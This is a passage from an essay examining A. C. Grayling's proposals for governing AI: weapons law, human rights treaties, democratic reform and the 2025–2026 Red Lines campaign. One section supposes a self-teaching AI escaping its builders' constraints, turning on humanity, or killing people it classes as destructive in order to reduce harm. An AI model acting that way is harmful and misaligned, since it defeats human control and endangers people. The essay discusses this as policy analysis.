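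Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". That overstates it, because the members haven't agreed to negotiate a treaty. The weapons are also arriving sooner than Grayling expected. In 2017 he cited expert opinion that they could be in operation before the middle of the century, but activists have told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own had already been used in war on a limited scale.

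Grayling's legal argument could help the reluctant governments. According to one draft, the new protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, and a government can ask why anyone needs a new treaty if existing law already excludes these weapons. A treaty could still add detail, because existing law requires discrimination and proportionality, Grayling's own tests, but doesn't specify how well a machine must perform, who should check it or which officer is accountable when it fails.

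Løvold thinks governments serious about rules must now seek them outside the convention, as they did with landmines. They could write a stronger text that way, but probably without Russia or the United States.

### Human rights law

All three tests belong to humanitarian law, which applies in war and permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. Human rights law sets out what states owe every person, in peace and in war. In peacetime, it allows police to kill only as a last resort to protect life. An armed robot that passed Grayling's tests on a battlefield could therefore still be unlawful at a border post in peacetime.

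Grayling has defended human rights for decades, but in his articles and interviews he doesn't propose them as the standard for judging technology. Heath, who goes through *For the Good of the World* chapter by chapter, doesn't report such a test either. The book covers technology in one chapter and rights in the next, which according to Heath discusses poverty, gender, structural injustice and the rival theories of John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Grayling treats rights as something technology can damage, and their absence as one reason governments fail to act, but a regulator couldn't use either idea to decide which uses of AI to allow.

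Others do propose human rights for that purpose. Chatham House's *Renewing human rights* (2023) presents them as a framework that helps governments protect dignity and autonomy as technology changes. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* argues on practical grounds that every country has joined at least some of the UN's human rights treaties and that agreeing on new principles would be difficult. This ought to appeal to Grayling, who is looking for values the whole world can share. But formal acceptance can mean little. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

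The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has turned the idea into a treaty. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the European Union signed on the first day. Members must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses.

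The Council of Europe's convention on AI covers harms for which Grayling has no rule, such as lost privacy and damaged elections. It excludes national defence, where his three rules on weapons would apply, and members needn't apply it to work that protects their national security. It also binds governments more tightly than companies, since each member may choose its own way of dealing with private firms. China took no part in drafting it, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022.

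### A bar on harm inside the machine

Grayling's other rule would bar AI systems themselves from harming people and the environment. When Jacobsen asked how to make increasingly independent computers friendly to humans, Grayling said it was "already a good thought" to build in this rule from the start. He hoped people might "infect" AI with the humanist principle of acting rationally and kindly.

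He immediately doubted that the bar would work. It works only if a system can't escape the constraints its builders set, and systems that teach themselves develop beyond their starting point. His worst case, in which a machine turns on humanity, comes from this doubt.

A rule against doing harm would forbid a machine to kill people it had classified as destructive, whereas an instruction to reduce harm in the world might lead it to kill them. Builders should therefore prefer the prohibition, but it would still need interpreting. For example, a ban on harming people or the environment doesn't settle whether a machine may help build a dam that would protect a town from floods but destroy a river's fish.

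A rule against harming people would at least prevent any machine that followed it from being an autonomous weapon, but armies that want such weapons would leave the rule out.

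## How he thinks agreement could be reached

Rules like these do little unless governments agree to keep them, and Grayling thinks governments will agree only if they can find shared values. He therefore has to answer relativism, the view that actions are right or wrong only relative to a culture or a person. If relativism is correct, a government does nothing wrong by building a weapon its culture approves of.

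### Achilles and Patroclus

In the 2021 article, Grayling hopes to find "commonalities" on which a joint response to the world's problems could rest. He takes an example from the *Iliad*. Achilles' grief at the death of his friend Patroclus in battle still moves readers 3,000 years later, which Grayling sees as a sign of shared human experience. According to Heath, the book also argues from what people have in common, defending a universal morality on the ground that all human beings share the same kind of nervous system.

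The rest of Homer's story is awkward for Grayling. Grieving for Patroclus, Achilles kills Hector, drags the body behind his chariot and slaughters twelve Trojan prisoners at Patroclus's funeral. Modern readers recognise his grief but are appalled by what he thinks it entitles him to do.

People who share the same kind of grief can also disagree about AI. Two parents may each have lost a child to a bomb, yet one may want face-recognition cameras in every station while the other fears how the police would use them. A mother whose son died in combat may want machines to do the fighting next time.

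The similarity of human nervous systems does support some rules. Nearly everybody wants to avoid pain and early death, so a ban on machines that kill at random would make sense in any culture. But this similarity doesn't settle how much privacy people should give up for safety, or whose soldiers should bear a risk.

Grayling mentions a harder objection without answering it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberal values such as liberty and equality will always compete. Berlin wasn't a relativist. He thought people could share all of these values and still have to give up some of one to get more of another. The two parents may both value safety and privacy, so showing them what they have in common wouldn't end their argument.

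Some critics also suspect that supposedly universal values are really Western ones. Philosophy Now's *The Diversity of Morals by Steven Lukes* cites Joseph Henrich, who calls Western societies WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. On this view, liberal values are a local peculiarity. Macwhirter reports that Grayling broadly upholds the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and admits that many people now see such rights as a Western imposition, but that he doesn't really try to resolve the clash.

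The history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives him a better answer than Homer does. Its drafters included a Chinese philosopher, P. C. Chang, and a Lebanese one, Charles Malik. Forty-eight countries voted for the Declaration, eight abstained and none voted against. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain liked to tell a story about people with opposed beliefs who agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

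Governments can likewise agree on a rule about AI for different reasons. One might ban autonomous weapons out of religious conviction and another because it fears plotters could use them in a coup. Grayling wants to settle the "underlying question of values" first, which may be slower. Relativism is probably not the main obstacle, since governments that quarrel over ideology are usually certain they are right.

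### Living together in Spain

Grayling doesn't want everyone to think alike. In the 2022 RNZ interview he distinguished relativism from pluralism, in which people who disagree live together peacefully without pretending that every view is equally true. His example was medieval Iberia, where Christians, Jews and Muslims lived in what historians call *convivencia* ("living together"). He said this takes "a great maturity of mind" and a great deal of good will.

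Historians dispute how harmoniously Muslims, Christians and Jews lived together in medieval Spain. Muslim rulers protected Christians and Jews but gave them a lower legal status and charged them a special tax. In 1066 a mob in Granada massacred many of the city's Jews, and in 1492 Ferdinand and Isabella expelled the Jews from Spain. Coexistence depended on good will and on rulers strong enough to keep the peace, and nobody has that kind of power over the United States and China.

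Pluralism also suits religion better than weapons, because a country can't ignore its neighbour's armed drones the way a family can ignore its neighbours' prayers. But pluralism can shorten the list of things that governments have to agree on. In his Sydney talk for the UNSW Centre for Ideas, Grayling said that the world needs unity only on the key issues. That is much less than the "higher ideological unity acceptable to all" he had asked for in 2021, and much easier to imagine.

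### The book's last chapter

Grayling's central claim in "The Solution", the last chapter of *For the Good of the World*, is that "genuine and effective democracy is the real key to solving the world's problems" (quoted by Macwhirter). He wants countries to adopt proportional representation, make voting compulsory from the age of 16 and educate their voters better. Heath adds that Grayling sets out what a "true global democracy" would involve and admits that his solutions are utopian.

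He explained his reasoning in Sydney. Even in countries that call themselves democracies, ministers think about the next election and their donors. He argues that if citizens were well informed and had a real voice, governments would have to serve everyone's interests, and would then see that this requires working with other governments.

Grayling's articles, talks and interviews contain no design for an international body to govern AI, and no reviewer reports one in the book. The reviewers don't report a formal role for scientists either. He rejects world government, which Bertrand Russell favoured, and asked his Australian audience to imagine Boris Johnson or Scott Morrison running it.

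Most of his proposals aim to change what governments see as harmful to themselves. According to the corollary to Grayling's Law, those in power block whatever would hurt them, so a reform helps if it makes them lose more by pursuing a dangerous technology or lose less by showing restraint.

**Proportional representation** gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes, so most governments need several parties. Grayling told RNZ that America's two-party system deepens its divisions. He thinks a coalition is less likely to carry out extreme policies. For example, a minister who wanted a weapon that a coalition partner's voters hated would risk bringing down the government.

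In Sydney, Grayling praised the Netherlands, where parties had spent about nine months of 2021 negotiating a coalition. That coalition fell in July 2023. Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom won the most seats in the next election and entered government in 2024. Macwhirter had already objected that proportional systems can give power to extremists, citing Norway, Finland and Israel. In Grayling's favour, the other Dutch parties refused to make Wilders prime minister.

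The voting system doesn't seem to decide a country's position on autonomous weapons. Austria and Brazil elect their lower houses proportionally, and both proposed treaty negotiations at the UN. Israel and Turkey also use proportional representation, yet diplomats named both as resisting binding rules. How threatened a government feels probably matters more. The reform also wouldn't affect China, whose leaders face no competitive elections. Any useful agreement on AI will need China's participation long before China becomes a democracy.

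**Citizens' assemblies** are a more promising idea. They bring together ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, to study a question and recommend an answer. In the method Grayling describes, known as deliberative democracy, the organisers provide reliable information and set ground rules, then the participants listen to each other's reasons before giving their own opinions. He says studies find that people become more like a jury, changing their minds and reaching joint conclusions.

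A citizens' assembly can make it safer for politicians to act. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent several weekends discussing abortion, which most politicians had avoided, and recommended legalising it. Two-thirds of voters then voted to lift the constitutional ban in 2018. But governments can ignore an assembly when its advice is expensive to follow. The French parliament weakened or dropped many of the proposals that 150 citizens had made on climate in 2020.

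Weapons present a further difficulty, which Grayling partly recognizes. He complains that the public has very little information about autonomous weapons. An assembly can't study what the army keeps secret, so it could deliberate more usefully about facial recognition in the streets than about missile software.

**Limits on political money** would make it less risky for politicians to offend an industry. In Carnegie Council's *Democracy and Its Crisis, with A. C. Grayling* (2017), he called for transparency, control over election spending and an end to the grip of party machines. Such limits matter more for AI now than they did then, because in 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, an American political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

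Grayling wrote about democracy again in *For the People*, his latest book on the subject. Good Reading's *For the People by A C Grayling* (2026) reports his concern about representatives who fail their constituents and the influence of big money. The publisher, Simon & Schuster, describes once-liberal countries turning to authoritarianism. If that description is right, the democracy he prescribed in 2022 has become harder to achieve.

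He told RNZ that the world needs **good institutions and constitutions** above all. He didn't say which ones, but a constitution can make restraint harder to undo. A new government can quickly cancel its predecessor's surveillance policy, whereas changing a constitutional right to privacy usually takes a large majority or a referendum. Bob Moore, who reviewed the book for Good Reading in 2022, says Grayling recognises how easily governments dismantle good policy.

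**Joint action by governments against corporations** is the closest Grayling comes to proposing enforcement. Asked in Sydney about companies too large for any one government to control, he said governments acting together could bring them "to heel". He cited European laws that let prosecutors in France or Germany pursue a company for corruption in Angola if it also operates in their country.

The European Union's AI Act already works in a similar way, since it applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. A company that wants European customers therefore has a reason to comply. The Act exempts military systems, though, and a government developing a weapon for its own army doesn't need European customers.

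### Letters, marches and riots

Grayling relies on public pressure to bring about these reforms. He recommends talking to people in pubs and supermarkets, writing letters and going out on the street when necessary. At the Wheeler Centre in Melbourne, he said that getting people to think is the first step towards motivating them to "rise up". He knows that reason alone rarely moves anyone, so he would combine it with stories about what these dangers would do to particular people.

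His model is Britain during the Blitz, when parties formed a government of national unity and most people cooperated. Ann Mossop, who chaired the Sydney discussion, asked how to achieve such unity without an enemy. He repeated the wartime example, which doesn't answer her question because the British united against Germany. A public united against China would be more likely to demand autonomous weapons than to give them up.

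Pressure can work when it comes from people a company needs. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Scientists and engineers can apply such pressure more effectively than most citizens because they are hard to replace. But other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

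Grayling predicts riots but doesn't recommend them. He told RNZ that if governments don't act as the dangers come closer, "you will get riots, uprisings" and activism "of a very virulent kind". If those fail too, he expects the catastrophes to overwhelm people. Macwhirter reports that he called for a general strike to reverse the Brexit vote, so he is willing to back strong protest short of rioting.

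There is a practical reason to prefer peaceful methods. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns to topple governments or gain territory between 1900 and 2006, and found that non-violent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. A campaign to regulate AI has a different aim, but violence would probably also frighten off the moderate supporters it needs.

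Grayling also predicts that change will come anyway, either by reasoned choice or because disaster forces it on people. This is more plausible for climate, where the damage builds up over decades, than for AI. A serious accident with an autonomous weapon might shock governments into a treaty, but the worst outcome of the singularity, as he describes it, would leave nobody to learn from it.

### Grounds for optimism

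The reviewer for Irish Tech News read the last chapter twice and struggled to find grounds for optimism in it. Macwhirter had hoped for radical new thinking about ethics and joked that, according to Grayling, the world could solve its problems "if we just vote Liberal Democrat". Heath was kinder and thought the proposals were a basis for further debate, though perhaps too Western. She found more hope for global agreement in what Grayling writes about tolerance.

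Grayling anticipated the objection, telling the Sydney audience that offering democracy as the solution might sound like telling passengers on a bus going over a cliff to eat a sandwich. He granted that success was "unlikely" but insisted there was no other way. He told RNZ that it may already be too late, but that giving up is still "not an option". In the 2021 article he had called it defeatist to act as though the chance had gone.

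Grayling gives a good reason to try, because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a great deal of work. But he doesn't give the reason to expect success that Irish Tech News wanted, and his argument doesn't help anyone choose what to work on. Somebody with a year to spare might do more for a treaty on autonomous weapons by improving verification than by campaigning to change how Britain elects its MPs.

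### The Red Lines campaign

Scientists and public figures have since tried to apply pressure much like the kind he recommends. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025. The call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) listed more than 200 prominent supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

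The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain uses of AI and certain behaviour by AI systems, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its examples included bans on mass surveillance and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. But it endorsed no particular ban and left the choice to scientists and diplomats, which made the call easier to sign but postponed the most difficult argument, over what to prohibit.

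Grayling would presumably approve of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but its *Individual Signatories* doesn't include him among the initial signatories. It does include Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whose question about the failings of democracy Mossop read out to Grayling in Sydney.

A year later, senior officials were asking for similar things. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. The campaign may have helped, but AI's rapid progress that year gave leaders plenty of other reasons to worry.

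Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly the same week that the United States would take no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) also reported that French President Emmanuel Macron asked for stronger oversight of AI models, then acknowledged that a global race to build them was under way and said France intended to take part in it.

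By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, António Guterres asked them to develop a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, within a year. That deadline falls almost eleven months after the campaign's. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants also urged support for an effort to keep the most advanced models under human control. The summit's declaration called for more investment in AI in poorer countries.
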